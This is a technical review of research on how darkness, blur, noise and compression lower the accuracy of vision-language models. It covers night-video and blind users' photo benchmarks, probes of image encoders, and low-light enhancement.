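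The 6.3-point gain from training on blurred pictures is more likely to reflect better reading, since both trained versions had learned the sentence form. But the researchers don't report the share of numbers read correctly without that training, or separate scores for blurred photographs. Severe blur still caused errors in another model they trained, LLaVA-1.5. Context offers little help in reading a voltage, and the model read 00.67 as 08.31.

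Separate text-reading software can also benefit from training on blurred images. In *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) applied heavy Gaussian blur to 4,013 pictures and asked 7,000 questions about the text in them. Qwen2-VL-2B alone answered 38.0% exactly right. Two other systems used separate software to transcribe the text, then had the same Qwen model answer from the transcript. Before training on blur, they scored 32.5% and 28.0%, so splitting the task did not help by itself. After training, they scored 42.8% and 57.5%.

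The 57.5% figure is doubtful, however. Vatsi and colleagues report an ANLS of only 0.54 for that system, but this average similarity should be at least 0.575, because each exact answer has a similarity of 1. One of the numbers must be wrong unless the two measures treated details such as capital letters differently. The gain from 32.5% to 42.8% does not have this problem.

Training can also reduce rewriting. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 300 pairs of clear and blurred pictures, which raised its exact transcriptions of blurred misspellings from 69.8% to 80.5%. They tested it only on misspelt words, so it may have become more likely to produce odd spellings in general. Testing it on blurred words with ordinary spellings would show whether it now transcribes text more faithfully.

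## Pictures actually taken at night or by people who cannot see the frame

Most of the tests so far used sharp, well-lit pictures that a program then degraded. Hawkeye's walking videos are an exception. Park and colleagues also compared DarkQA's simulated noise with real photographs, but did not measure the models' accuracy on those photographs. Tests on real night recordings and on photographs taken by blind people confirm that darkness and blur lower accuracy. They also suggest that simulations can overstate or understate the loss.

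### The same walk by day and by night

*EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 3,658 questions about 90 night videos. All the videos show a walking person's view, and 70 have a matching daytime version. Fifty of these pairs are computer renderings of homes, with the same camera path under different lighting. The other 20 pairs are real recordings from Sofia. The wearer of a head-mounted camera filmed a route by day, then repeated it at night while watching the daytime video on a phone to match its pace and viewpoint. The remaining 20 videos were recorded at night in Oxford and have no daytime version.

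Accuracy fell by 32.8% from day to night on the rendered pairs and by 25.0% on the real ones. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the daytime score. Night accuracy averaged about 18% on the rendered pairs, so daytime accuracy was about 51% on the first reading and 27% on the second. The drops are averages over all ten models. For individual models, the paper tabulates only the night scores, in percent:

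| Model | Rendered homes | Sofia | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.3 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19.0 | 22.6 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 17.2 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.3 | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| EgoGPT (trained on first-person video) | 14.8 | 11.5 | 12.4 |

At night, the models' accuracy fell more on questions about recognising objects and reading text than on questions about navigation and counting. In the Sofia videos, the models named objects correctly 14% of the time and counted correctly 19% of the time. Counting and navigation were already hard for the models by day, though, so accuracy on those questions had less room to fall.

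Two design choices probably make the gap larger than it would be for everyday questions. The questions were generated under instructions to make them harder to answer in low light, and the scoring counts "cannot tell" as wrong unless the reference answer says the same. In one example, a model read the price of milk correctly by day but said at night that it was too dark to tell. The benchmark scores that answer the same as a wrong price, though a shopper would much prefer it.

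A separate matching task gives day and night figures for individual models. The model must pick which of ten daytime clips shows the same place as a query clip, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Rendered, day query | Rendered, night query | Sofia, day query | Sofia, night query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 54.1% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.4% | 27.7% | 73.9% | 56.3% |

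GPT-4.1's margin over chance falls by a third on rendered night clips but only a tenth on real ones. Part of each loss comes from matching pictures with different lighting, which is harder even when both are clear. Still, this is the second task in which rendered nights lower accuracy more than real ones. One likely reason is that a real camera adjusts its exposure to the dark, whereas the researchers made the rendered nights by changing the lights in the scene.

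Zhang and colleagues argue that the renderings are a good stand-in for real night pictures because models that do well on one do well on the other. The correlation between models' scores on the renderings and on the real pictures is 0.94 for Sofia and 0.86 for Oxford. However, strong models usually lead on any set of questions, so these correlations support using renderings to rank models, but not to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

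The rendered night scenes also come in three levels of difficulty. Average accuracy is 18.5% in moderate darkness, 15.9% in deeper darkness with more noise, and 13.0% when motion blur is added. According to the paper, the scenes and questions stayed the same across levels. But the published percentages fit totals of 1,430, 387 and 212 questions respectively, so the levels can't all contain the same questions, and harder scenes may explain some of the decline.

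### A navigation test with no average loss at night

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VLAN*, found almost no difference between day and night. Their benchmark, from November 2026, asks models to guide people and robots around obstacles. The score combines the average success rate at giving directions to a humanoid robot, a blind person and a wheelchair user (L) with the average success rate at steering a drone and a four-legged robot (A):

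score = 2 · L · A / (L + A)

| Model | Daytime | Night | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.390 | 0.423 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.335 | 0.347 | 0.299 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.195 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.260 | 0.272 | 0.233 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.190 | 0.209 | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.047 |
| Average | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.228 |

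Four of the seven models do better at night than by day, and all seven do worse at dusk. Since dusk is brighter than night, the amount of light can't explain this order.

Street lighting and automatic exposure might make the ground look darker in pictures taken at dusk than in pictures taken at night. At night, lamps light the pavement and the camera brightens the rest. At dusk, the lamps may still be off, and a camera that sets its exposure for a bright sky leaves the ground dark. This is plausible, but Hu and colleagues don't report how bright the pictures are.

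The way they made the pictures may also have made the night scenes easier. They rebuilt scenes from video with Gaussian splatting, the technique behind SpaceDG, and inserted virtual obstacles. Gaussian splatting fits one set of coloured blobs to many frames, which tends to average out random noise. The night scenes may therefore be dark but have little noise, and in other tests darkness without noise did little harm until it was extreme.

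A simpler explanation is that the scenes differ. The test does not show the same scenes by day, at dusk and at night, and it uses only 100 scenes. If these have the same mix of lighting as the full collection, about 25 are night scenes and 13 are dusk scenes. A few difficult obstacles among those 13 could lower every model's score at dusk, so the agreement between models is weak evidence that the lighting is responsible.

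The models may also hardly need the pictures. Their input includes text that describes where the goal and the obstacle are, and for the robots it also states on which side to pass. Qwen3-VL-8B named the wrong kind of obstacle in more than half of its successful steering runs. Without a baseline test that leaves out the images, the equal scores are poor evidence that models interpret night images as well as daytime ones.

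### Product photographs by blind people

A blind person photographing a package cannot check whether the picture is sharp or whether the package is upright and fully in the frame. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe pictures. Sixty-six used it at least weekly to identify products, and 54 usually needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good picture was the hardest part. They thought poor framing, blur and distance affected descriptions the most, and lighting and rotation somewhat less.

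Mistakes can be dangerous. One respondent, whose husband is allergic to peaches, had a tool that described canned pears as canned peaches. Yet more than half of respondents said they rarely or never check a product description with a sighted person.

The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 product photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people. Of these, 729 had no faults and 1,130 had at least one. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "beans" was not enough for a can of light red kidney beans. The team checked all 7,436 captions by hand.

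| Fault | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
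| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any fault | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

The gap between the commercial and open models is much wider on faulty photographs. GPT-4.1 leads Llama by 12 points on good photographs and by 36 on those with all three faults. The researchers ran the two open models at 4-bit precision to fit their hardware, which may have made the models slightly worse. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

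Faults often occur together, as 59% of the faulty photographs had more than one. To see whether blur and poor framing make each other worse, suppose that each leaves GPT-4.1 the same share of its correct answers as it does alone. The expected accuracy with both is then

0.985 × (0.783 / 0.985) × (0.836 / 0.985) = 0.665

The actual figure is 71.1%, so the two faults together do slightly less harm than this rule predicts. The same is true of the other three models. With blur and rotation together, GPT-4.1 scores 57.3%, well below the 70.8% the rule predicts, but only 75 photographs had that combination. Developers can therefore get a rough idea of the combined harm from tests that apply one fault at a time, if they multiply the losses instead of using only the largest one.

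Real blur reduces accuracy here about as much as simulated blur did in tests of reading. GPT-4.1 loses about 20% of its correct answers and Llama 42%, compared with the average loss of 29% that Cheng, Wu and Chang found with simulated motion blur on pictures of text. Blur reduced accuracy far less on Ferdous's food photographs. This fits the difference between the tasks, because identifying a product's brand and variety usually requires reading the lettering. However, the VizWiz label "blur" covers both movement and poor focus, and nobody measured the length of the streaks.

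Rotation appears to reduce accuracy more in these photographs than in simulations. Molmo's accuracy drops from 87% to 35% on rotated product photographs, while a simulated 30-degree rotation was not among the five worst distortions for any model on MMBench. The product photographs marked as rotated were more than 45 degrees off, and at some angles an object is still recognisable but its label is hard to read.

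The study can't settle how much low light matters, since too few of the photographs were too dark for the researchers to analyse separately.

### What a camera changes in the dark

Most simulations of low light produce a dark file, but a real camera compensates with a longer exposure and higher gain. Suppose a street gets 10,000 lux on an overcast day and 10 lux from lamps at night, a difference of ten stops. A video camera that used an exposure of 1/1,000 of a second by day can lengthen it to 1/30 at night, which recovers about five stops, and higher gain can make up the other five. The night picture is then as bright as the daytime one, but its photon signal-to-noise ratio is 5.5 times lower and any motion streaks are 33 times as long.

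A simulation that only darkens the picture leaves out the noise and blur of real night photos. It can underestimate or overestimate the loss of accuracy, depending on how much it darkens the picture and how sensitive the model is to noise.

A phone's night mode merges several frames to collect more light. Eight frames collect eight times as much, or three more stops, which would reduce the 5.5-fold loss in signal-to-noise ratio to about twofold. But night mode works best on still scenes, and its noise suppression can smear small lettering. A head-mounted video camera has less time to combine exposures because it has to deliver a new frame every fraction of a second. EgoNight's real recordings are therefore a better guide to smart glasses and similar devices than to a phone photograph of a restaurant menu.

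Real night lighting is often coloured as well as uneven. In one EgoNight video, strong red light made two of five doors nearly invisible and the model counted three, an error that uniform darkening can't reproduce.

### What real collections cannot control

Zhang and colleagues judged the lighting in the Oxford videos to be more difficult than in the others, yet GPT-4.1 scored highest there. They suspect that the questions were too easy, because the annotators had no daytime version to show them what the darkness hid and could ask only about what they could make out. The product study by Garg and colleagues has a similar bias, because it excluded photographs that at least three of five people found unrecognisable and products the researchers couldn't identify. The 75% they report for GPT-4.1 on faulty photographs is therefore probably higher than blind users would get across all their attempts.

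Another problem with unpaired collections is that the good and bad pictures show different things. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Where It Counts*, compared 50 hand-picked dark pictures from each of three collections with the full test sets. Their captioning model mentioned the important objects in the right order less often for the dark pictures. On one collection, the ordering score fell from 0.60 to 0.53. This result is too weak to support a conclusion about low light, because the dark pictures may have shown more complicated scenes. In addition, another model wrote the reference captions from the same dark pictures, so a mistake that both models made would count as correct.

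Even EgoNight's Sofia pairs do not match exactly, because shops close, people and cars move on, and the wearer never repeats a walk perfectly. Researchers could get a cleaner comparison by putting a phone on a tripod and photographing the same shelf while dimming the room one stop at a time, first with automatic exposure and then with fixed settings. The difference in accuracy between the two series would show how much the camera's adjustments help a model.

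## What degradation does inside the image encoder

Accuracy tests measure only a model's final answer, so they cannot show where inside the model a dark or blurred picture caused an error. There are three main possibilities. The image encoder may produce such similar vectors for a cat and a dog that no later stage can separate them. The small network that links the encoder to the language model may lose a difference that the encoder's vectors still contain. Finally, the language model may receive enough visual evidence but still give the answer that the question alone makes likely.

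Probes can help tell these apart. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict the right answer from the vectors at one point in a model, without changing the model.

| Where the model loses the answer | Probe on the encoder's output | Probe after the link | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Link | right | wrong | wrong |
| Language model | right | right | wrong |

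Asking the same question without the picture also helps. If the model gives the same wrong answer both times, the answer probably came more from learned expectations than from the picture. A probe trained on clean pictures can fail on blurred ones merely because blur has shifted all the vectors away from those it was trained on. If a probe trained on blurred pictures succeeds, the vectors still contained the difference between cat and dog.

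### Vectors that become more alike

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how degradation affects the vectors of CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, so it can name an object by finding the phrase with the vector closest to the picture's, such as "a photo of a cat". LLaVA-1.5 and several other VLMs use a CLIP image encoder.

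The researchers applied the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, at five severities, to three collections of labelled pictures. They then calculated two quantities:

between-class variance = average squared distance from each class's mean vector to the overall mean

within-class variance = average squared distance from each picture's vector to its class's mean

Ideally, between-class variance is high and within-class variance is low. Both fell as severity rose under every corruption. Bao and colleagues call this variance collapse.

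Suppose an encoder represents each picture with three numbers. The first is 0.6 for a cat and −0.6 for a dog, the second is 0.8 indoors and −0.8 outdoors, and the third measures how degraded the picture is. In clean pictures the third number is 0, so every vector has length 1. If degradation raises the third number to 1, the vector's length becomes √2, and CLIP divides all three numbers by √2 to bring the length back to 1.

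| | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | Degradation | Between-class variance | Within-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ±0.6 | ±0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Degraded | ±0.42 | ±0.57 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Both variances halve because all the vectors now share a large component that has nothing to do with cats or dogs. Bao and colleagues derive the same effect for a simplified encoder:

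between-class variance = m² / (m² + b + s² · (d² + n))

Here m² is the strength of the class signal, b is the strength of irrelevant content such as the background, and s is the severity of the degradation. The shared trace of the degradation has strength d², and random noise has strength n. In the example, m² = 0.36, b = 0.64, s = 1, d² = 1 and n = 0.

In the example, the first number still separates every cat from every dog, so variance collapse alone does not prove that the encoder has lost the information needed to tell them apart. But the gap between cat and dog shrinks from 1.2 to 0.85, so a random disturbance of a given size causes more mistakes. The shared component can also resemble one caption more than another, which pulls every picture towards that caption.

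Across the clean pictures and all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the correlation between accuracy and between-class variance was 0.98 on CIFAR-100, 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on ImageNet. Rising severity lowers both, so some of this correlation would appear even if the lower variance did not cause the errors.

The type of damage affected how far accuracy fell. These are CLIP's accuracies in percent at the highest severity, with a different size of encoder for each collection:

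| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.3 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Photon noise | 40.0 | 21.4 | 29.4 |
| Motion blur | 64.5 | 43.1 | 41.0 |
| JPEG | 56.7 | 32.4 | 42.2 |
| Reduced contrast | 64.5 | 34.5 | 35.1 |

Accuracy and between-class variance fall together, so noise probably brings the classes closest together at these strengths. JPEG compression lowers accuracy more than motion blur does on the two CIFAR datasets, but not on ImageNet. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so one 8×8 JPEG block covers a sixteenth of the image. The benchmark's "brightness" corruption lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 81.4%, but it makes images lighter, so this result is not evidence about low light.

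There is good evidence that CLIP's encoder fails to use some of the information in noisy pictures. Bao and colleagues' correction method adjusts the encoder's normalisation weights and the text vectors at test time, without the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 40.0% to 62.4% under photon noise, but only from 88.3% to 91.6% on clean pictures. It recovered about half of the accuracy lost to photon noise and motion blur but only a fifth of that lost to JPEG compression, which would make sense if compression had destroyed more of the information.

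*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) attributes most of the damage to what happens after the encoder. It studied systems that score a CLIP vector on describable concepts and then use those scores to choose a label. Under the most severe corruptions of bird photographs, the vectors kept an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with their clean versions. Yet the highest-scoring concept changed in 89–100% of pictures, and accuracy fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. The paper concludes that the encoder largely preserves a vector's direction, but the concept stage changes the ranking of concepts.

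A cosine similarity of 0.73 is an angle of 43 degrees, which isn't obviously small. In the cat and dog example, a clean picture and its degraded version have a similarity of 0.71, yet the encoder has lost no information about the animal. Clean photographs of two different bird species could easily be more similar than that, so a 43-degree change might erase the distinction between them. Cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases, but a probe trained on corrupted pictures could.

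Both studies also use one vector for the whole picture. A VLM usually receives hundreds of vectors for separate patches, and a question about a price tag may depend on two or three of them. Damage to those few could make the answer wrong while barely changing a whole-picture average.

### What encoders record about the camera

Real encoders also store something like the "degradation" number in the example. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 encoders and found that their vectors contain information about how a picture was taken and processed.

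The compression test used ImageNet pictures saved as JPEGs at quality 75, 85 or 95, with colour at full or reduced resolution. A person would hardly notice the differences between these six combinations. A linear probe was used to identify which combination each picture had, a task where guessing would be right 17% of the time. The probe's accuracy could exceed 80% with encoders trained on pictures and captions, as CLIP is.

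Researchers collected about 356,000 photographs from Flickr and covered the central 95% of each so that the probes couldn't rely on content, such as guessing a short exposure because the picture shows a bird in flight. The probes still predicted the exposure time, ISO setting and camera maker better than chance from the remaining border. Their accuracy in identifying the maker was above 20% for all the caption-trained encoders and above 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance.

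Ramos and colleagues tested whether such a trace can outweigh what the picture shows. They labelled each test picture by looking up the training pictures with the most similar vectors. For a dog photograph saved at quality 75, for example, one arrangement had all the training dogs at quality 75 and everything else at quality 95. The opposite arrangement had the dogs at quality 95 and everything else at quality 75. An encoder that ignored compression would do equally well in both. Many encoders did not, and the gap between the two arrangements was largest for JPEG settings and for caption-trained encoders.

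They found the same effect with cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern phone and an older digital camera, then searched for the other photo of the same subject. An encoder that was almost always right could fall below 85% accuracy just because all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

These arrangements are deliberately extreme. When the test picture's compression differed from that of every training picture, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the pictures matched. Sending one compressed photograph to a VLM is closer to this case, so traces of mild compression probably explain little of the accuracy that VLMs lose. They matter more when picture quality is correlated with content, for example if a shop photographs its damaged returns in a dim warehouse and everything else in a studio.

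These traces seem to come from links in the training data between how an image was processed and what it shows. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on ImageNet pictures whose JPEG settings they had tied to object classes with varying strictness. With no tie, a probe could barely predict the settings. The stricter the tie, the better the probe predicted them and the more compression interfered with naming objects. The encoders also became more sensitive to resizing and camera type, which the researchers had not tied to anything.

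Exposure works in a similar way. In a large web collection, photographs captioned as birds and as kitchens had clearly different exposure times. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each, varying how strongly camera settings were linked to topics. Camera settings interfered most with the encoding of content in encoders trained on the set with the strongest link. A long exposure could therefore shift an encoder slightly towards kitchens and away from birds, but the experiment did not test individual mistakes of this kind.

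*Uniformity First* (2025) tested whether mentioning image damage in the text prompt would restore CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions. It used phrases such as "a photo of a dog corrupted by" followed by the type of damage, with ten synonyms for each type. Accuracy did not recover, and the paper concludes that CLIP represents concepts of image quality poorly. This result is compatible with the finding that CLIP's vectors contain a lot of information about picture quality. A probe can learn where the image encoder records compression, but CLIP's text encoder may never have learned to connect words for compression with the same place.

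### The loss at each stage

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports results from probes at all the points in the table at the start. Models were shown everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC collection and asked to choose the central object from a list. The corruptions were motion blur, defocus blur, snow and four kinds of noise. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters.

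| Model | Pictures | Probe on encoder | Probe after link | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | 96.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| | Motion blur | 93.2 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| | Photon noise | 89.5 | 88.5 | 86.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Clean | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| | Motion blur | 92.2 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| | Photon noise | 89.0 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| InstructBLIP | Clean | 98.0 | 98.6 | 70.0 |
| | Motion blur | 95.6 | 95.8 | 70.5 |
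| | Photon noise | 95.7 | 96.1 | 69.0 |

The damage appears in the encoder, and the later stages add little to it. Chandhok and colleagues call the link the least robust stage, but its average loss over the seven corruptions was at most 0.8 points greater than the encoder's.

Written answers lost the fewest points. Chandhok and colleagues' explanation is that information was already failing to reach the answer when the pictures were clean, so losing some of it had little effect. The small drop therefore need not mean that the language model repaired any of the damage. Consistent with this explanation, LLaVA-1.5's written answers were 6.6 points less accurate than the probe on its encoder with clean pictures, but only 3.4 points less accurate on average with corrupted ones. The probe results may also exaggerate the encoder's loss if the probes were trained only on clean pictures, because part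 of the drop would then come from unfamiliar vectors.

Naming the main object from a short list is easy, and the probes stayed near 90% even under noise. On finer distinctions, the loss in the language model is much larger, even when the images are not degraded. On clean photographs of dog breeds, a probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder was right 91.9% of the time, while the model's written answer was right only 19.9% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the probe learned from labelled examples of those breeds, while only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. Still, the encoder had clearly separated the breeds. With a 34-billion-parameter language model, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT's written answers rose from 31.0% to 49.4%, still far below its encoder's 91%. The corruption test did not include dog breeds, so it does not show whether blur would hurt the encoder more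 on such fine distinctions.

These tests also give the language model little basis for overriding the picture with its own expectations. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, scored 8.7% on the Pascal questions without pictures, barely above the 6.6% expected from guessing. Blurred misspellings, which models often corrected in Cheng and colleagues' test, are better suited to measuring how a model weighs a picture against text. But even those errors could come from the encoder. If a probe could still tell "ieopard" from "leopard" in the blurred picture's vectors, the language model would have overridden usable evidence, whereas if the probe also failed, the model would have had little but expectation to go on.

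### Degraded pictures that raise accuracy

Models sometimes score higher on degraded pictures. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this the visual quality paradox in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested three models on pictures with noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog. The table gives percent accuracy on MathVista (mathematical questions about pictures), the ScienceQA questions that come with a picture, and TextVQA (a reading test).

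| Model | Pictures | MathVista | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Clean | 23.3 | 64.9 | 58.2 |
| | Gaussian noise | 24.2 | 65.6 | 56.5 |
| | Motion blur | 24.4 | 65.1 | 54.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Clean | 26.5 | 71.3 | 63.8 |
| | Gaussian noise | 29.8 | 72.2 | 59.1 |
| | Motion blur | 25.2 | 71.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Clean | 61.6 | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| | Gaussian noise | 57.5 | 75.8 | 65.5 |
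| | Motion blur | 56.6 | 75.8 | 61.4 |

Most of the gains are small. Averaged over the five degradations, LLaVA-1.5 gained 1.1 points on MathVista, and LLaVA-1.6 gained 0.35 on ScienceQA. If Xing and colleagues used MathVista's standard 1,000-question version, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. LLaVA-1.6's 4.2-point gain in fog is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also the largest gain among many comparisons.

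Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by far the strongest of the three models on MathVista, did not improve in any of the 35 combinations of degradation and test score. The LLaVA models may have got little from the images even before degradation, which may also explain the small losses on MMMU-Pro. A no-image baseline would test this.

Xing and colleagues suggest instead that degradation helps a model to concentrate. They measured how strongly each part of the picture influenced LLaVA-1.5's answers, and divided this by the influence of the same part when the model wrote a general description. They then calculated the entropy of the resulting map:

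entropy = −Σ p · log₂(p), summed over the parts of the picture

where p is each part's share of the attention. If four parts have equal shares, the entropy is 2 bits. If one part has 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.24 bits. On ScienceQA, entropy generally fell as degradation increased, so attention became more concentrated.

Concentrated attention can still be in the wrong place. Blur may leave fewer distinct objects to attend to, which would lower the entropy whether or not the remaining objects mattered. The researchers show one picture in which attention settles on the relevant area, and another in which noise helps an internal vector point to the word "plants". These examples are suggestive, but they don't link the change in attention to the gain in accuracy. Testing that link would require checking whether the questions with the largest fall in entropy were also the ones that models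 went from getting wrong to getting right.

### Failing to see or failing to know

A wrong answer about a blurred picture may have nothing to do with the blur. Someone who asks where a moth lives needs a model that can recognise the species and also recall its range. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these failures with a series of checks:

1. Does the model recognise the subject? It must say yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same type. Random answers would pass one time in 16.
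2. If it does not recognise the subject in the degraded picture, did it do so in the original? If so, degradation destroyed the evidence the model needed. If not, the subject is unknown to it.
3. If it recognises the subject, does it answer the question correctly?
4. If not, does it succeed when the question includes the subject's name? If so, the model has the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. If it still fails, it lacks the fact.

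In one example, a model recognised a pale tussock moth in a photograph but gave its native range as the East Coast of North America, when the species lives in Europe and Asia. A sharper photograph would not have helped, because the model had already identified the moth correctly.

Vo and colleagues applied the checks to four open models, using nearly 7,000 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They excluded every question that any of the models could answer from a white image. To make the models fail to see a subject, they blurred, shrank and JPEG-compressed the images and added noise, in increasing amounts, until recognition failed. This shows that degradation as a whole caused a failure, but not which type of degradation did. They also balanced the number of these failures against the number of subjects the models didn't know, so the results don't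 show how often either occurs in ordinary use.

They then trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model wrote anything. The vectors at the end of the image tokens best predicted whether the model would recognise the subject, while those at the end of the prompt were better for predicting whether it would answer correctly. An app could use such a probe to request a new photograph only when one would help. In a trial that matched each predicted failure with a remedy, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. However, some remedies supplied the subject's name or the missing fact, so the gain is not an estimate of how much accuracy a better picture would recover.

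### How much of this applies to low light

Most of these findings come from blur, noise and compression, so applying them to low light is an extrapolation. None of the corruptions used by Bao, Chandhok, Xing, Vo and their colleagues darkens the image. The closest is Bao and colleagues' reduced contrast, which narrows the range of tones as underexposure does but doesn't darken the whole image.

Ramos and colleagues came closest to testing real low light. In addition to the Flickr photographs, they used ImageNet-ES, a collection of ImageNet pictures that other researchers had photographed again under different lighting and camera settings, with ISO values up to 12,800. Probes on the encoders' vectors identified the shutter speed and ISO setting with accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the vectors contain information about how the camera exposed a picture. The probes did not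 measure whether the same vectors still distinguished the objects in it.

The findings about photon noise are the safest to apply to real dark pictures, because those pictures contain it. Darkening without noise changes every picture in much the same way, like the shared component in the cat and dog example, so it could make vectors more alike while leaving objects separable. DarkQA's results for brightened noise-free pictures are consistent with this, but they don't show whether the encoder or the language model had failed to use the dark versions.

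DarkQA's paired pictures would be a good way to test where the model's tendency to answer "no" in the dark arises. Researchers could train a probe to detect beds from the encoder's vectors for pictures darkened by nine stops, then compare its results with the model's answers. If the probe detected beds where the model answered "no", the error would arise after the encoder. If the probe failed even on the noise-free pictures, the encoder would be the stage to fix, either by retraining it or by brightening pictures before encoding them.

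## Brightening dark pictures and using raw sensor data

Brightening a dark picture or switching to raw sensor data can help show whether information was lost, and at what stage. If brightening the finished 8-bit file restores a model's accuracy, the file still contained the evidence and the model failed to use it. If accuracy returns only when the model receives raw data, the camera's processing had discarded the evidence. If neither helps, the sensor may never have recorded the evidence, or the model may be unable to use it in any form. These conclusions hold only if nothing besides the picture changes, and in most tests so far something else does.

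### What brightening can and cannot undo

The simplest way to brighten a dark picture is to multiply every pixel value by the same number. For a gamma-encoded picture darkened by 9 stops, that number is 2^(9/2.2), or about 17. Without noise, this restores each value to within about 9 levels of the original, but it can't recover edges that rounding has erased.

Noise comes back too. Zhang, Zou and Fu (2026), in *Unified RAW Image Exposure Correction and Restoration*, describe an underexposed raw picture as

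recorded value = r · (true value) + noise

where r is the fraction of light left. Dividing by r gives

recorded value / r = true value + noise / r

At five stops r is 1/32, so the correction multiplies both the scene and the noise by 32. Plain brightening therefore adds no information and can only move the existing information into the range of pixel values the model was trained on.

Low-light enhancement software is usually designed to remove noise as well, which can do harm, partly by smoothing out fine detail. Averaging a square of n×n pixels divides random noise by n, which helps with a large surface such as a sofa. But a line one pixel wide fills only 1/n of the square, so its contrast falls by a factor of n too. The line is no easier to tell from the noise, and it is now n pixels wide and may run into its neighbours. Learned software avoids some of this by smoothing less across edges,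 but in a noisy picture it can't locate the edges reliably.

Brightening can also shift colours. After a loss of 9 stops, a white wall has a value of 15 in all three channels. If the blue value is one level too low, multiplying by 17 gives 255, 255 and 238, which is a pale yellow. A network that has learned what rooms usually look like can also fill a murky area with plausible texture, much as a generative codec does.

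### DarkIR on the dark rooms

Park and colleagues ran the DarkQA pictures through DarkIR, a neural network from 2025 that restores low-light photographs, before giving them to the models. LLaVA-OneVision-8B, which gets 75.7% of the questions right with the original pictures, shows both the benefit and the harm:

| Pictures | Accuracy, dark | Accuracy after DarkIR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 stops, no noise | 75.3% | 75.1% |
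| 4 stops, noise | 69.0% | 61.1% |
| 9 stops, no noise | 52.2% | 72.6% |
| 9 stops, noise | 41.3% | 66.0% |

At 9 stops, DarkIR recovers 87% of the lost accuracy without noise and 72% with it. As the six-model averages suggested, most of the visual information was still in the file. However, some of the recovery may have come from DarkIR adding things that rooms usually contain, so these percentages don't measure exactly how much information survived.

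About 10 points are still missing on the noisy 9-stop pictures. More than half of that gap probably comes from the noise and the simulated raw processing, because the same model loses 5.4 points on noisy pictures only 2 stops darker than the originals. The remaining 4 points or so would then come from coarse rounding and DarkIR's errors, which is close to the 3 points still missing when there is no noise.

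In DarkQA, the noise is equally strong relative to the signal at every level, and the 4-stop pictures are rounded more finely than the 9-stop ones, so they contain at least as much information. Yet after DarkIR the model does 5 points worse on them, so the software must be damaging evidence that was in the pictures.

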